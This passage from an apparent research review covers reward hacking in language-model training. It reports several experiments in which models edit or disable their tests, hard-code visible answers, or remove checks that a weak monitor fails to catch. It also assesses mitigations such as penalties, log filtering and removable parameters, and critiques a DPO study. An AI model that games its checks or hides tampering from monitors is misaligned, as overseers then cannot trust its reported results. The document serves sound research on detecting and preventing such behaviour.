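A low tampering rate after imitation, even 0.1 per cent, is also a poor predictor of how long a model will stay honest in online training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 online training runs on LeetCode problems in which a model could write its own tests or hard-code the visible ones, and measured how many steps passed before half of all answers were hacks. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that level than models that hacked less. Sampling more answers per problem shortened the time, probably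 because the model discovered rare hacks sooner. Putting easy problems first also seemed to shorten it, perhaps because the model could earn few rewards honestly on the later, harder problems.

### Penalising edits during online training

To delete tampering traces, someone must check each trace against the intended reward, but only once, before training starts. Where that isn't possible, a designer can penalise tampering online. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after it had imitated the contaminated log. They lowered the reward for a tampering answer from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and each penalty brought tampering below 20 per cent. Larger penalties worked better, as one would expect from the value gap. The model can eventually solve 78 per cent of the puzzles, so honest work would then earn slightly more on average than a tampering reward of 0.75, but early in training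 tampering may still earn more reward.

Telling the model in the prompt not to edit the test worked faster but did more harm. With the stricter wording, the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

In Countdown-Code, a simple comparison of files catches every edit, so the penalty can cover them all. Ward and colleagues deliberately used a monitor that missed some tampering. It recognised tests that accept anything, but not tests that had lost only the check that each number appears once. With a penalty based on this monitor, Qwen3-8B stopped writing tests that accept anything. It removed the number check in about 26 per cent of its answers, but the monitor detected no tampering.

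The paper's own method adds two small sets of parameters to the model and leaves the reward unchanged. Answers that the monitor flags update only one set during training, while other answers update both. After training, the designer removes the set trained on the flagged answers. The full model disabled its tests in up to 38 per cent of answers during training, but after the removal it almost never tampered in any way. On a version of the task without editable tests, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before.

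### Agent logs in which half the episodes are hacks

Preference methods, like value-based ones, seem to be untested on agent logs that contain tampering. The closest experiment is a second one by Ward and colleagues, who used plain imitation to fine-tune Qwen3-32B on logs from Terminal Wrench, a collection of long coding episodes by leading language models. Half of the episodes they chose were reward hacks, in which the agent earned a passing score while subverting the task. Some of these hacks may not be tampering in the strict sense.

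A simulated monitor recognised a random 20 per cent of the hacks. Deleting those episodes lowered the share of hacks in the log only from 50 to 44 per cent. On 99 new tasks, only the models trained on the full log and on this partly filtered log hacked in more than about 5 per cent of cases. Training on a perfectly filtered log kept the rate below that level.

When Ward and colleagues told the models to subvert the tasks, the model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked in roughly 30 per cent of cases, about the same as the original model. Filtering had kept the model from learning to hack from the log, but couldn't remove the ability it already had. The model trained with removable parameters never hacked, even under these instructions. Each method had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

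### Stronger pessimism before online training

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting from a more cautious offline policy made the online stage worse. This is a reason to doubt that more caution offline would stop online training from amplifying any tampering that remains after imitation. The evidence is indirect, because the policy in the experiment could game a flawed learned reward but had no means of tampering with it.

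The offline stage used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here π_ref is the starting model and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. β acts like λ in a KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

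Sahoo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B at three strengths, with β at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, then trained each version online on school mathematics problems. The reward came from three small reward models trained on general preference data, and the true measure was the share of exactly correct answers. To measure the damage, they divided the learned reward and the true measure by their starting values, subtracted the second result from the first, and added up the positive differences over the run. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 and then to 145.8.

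Three totals are very little evidence for a trend. If β had no effect, they would still be in increasing order one time in six. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation as statistically significant, which three points can't support. It also fits a curve with three free parameters, which passes exactly through the points. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this fit is little evidence of the curve's true shape.

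The online stage differed across the three versions too, because its penalty for departing from the offline policy was also proportional to β. The experiment therefore can't show whether caution in the offline stage or in the online stage produced the differences.

The measure of damage is also a problem. For most of the run the difference was negative, meaning that the learned reward had risen less than the true reward relative to their starting values. Reward hacking should produce the opposite, although the paper describes the result as the learned reward overestimating performance. For the smallest β, the difference swung to about −3 million, possibly because the formula divided by a starting value near zero. If the first accuracy measurement was zero, the formula would divide by about 0.00000012, and a later accuracy of 36 per cent would give a difference of −3 million. The swing might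 then reflect an improvement in true performance, which the total would ignore because it counts only positive differences.

Sahoo and colleagues explain their result by *entropy*, a measure of how varied a policy's outputs are. They argue that a large β lowers entropy, which leaves online training fewer ways to improve the policy and makes it more likely to exploit the reward models' errors. But the three offline policies had nearly equal entropies, about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most cautious policy's entropy rose slightly during online training.

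The paper's proposition states that entropy never rises with β, but its proof sketch and appendix both derive that it never falls. The derivation leaves out a term that depends on the starting model, and with that term included, entropy can rise or fall as β increases. In the 10,000-decision log with 1 per cent tampering, a stronger KL penalty makes the policy more predictable, because the policy stays close to a log that is almost all honest work. But in the state with two honest actions, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 makes the policy less predictable.

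Countdown-Code would allow a better test of the same idea. A designer could train copies of one model by DPO on pairs that include tampering, using five or more values of β, then give every copy the same online training with the same penalty and count edited files. The result is hard to predict. A larger β should usually make tampering rarer at the start if the original model seldom tampers, but the runs by Deng and colleagues show that a lower starting rate doesn't reliably delay the point at which tampering takes over.
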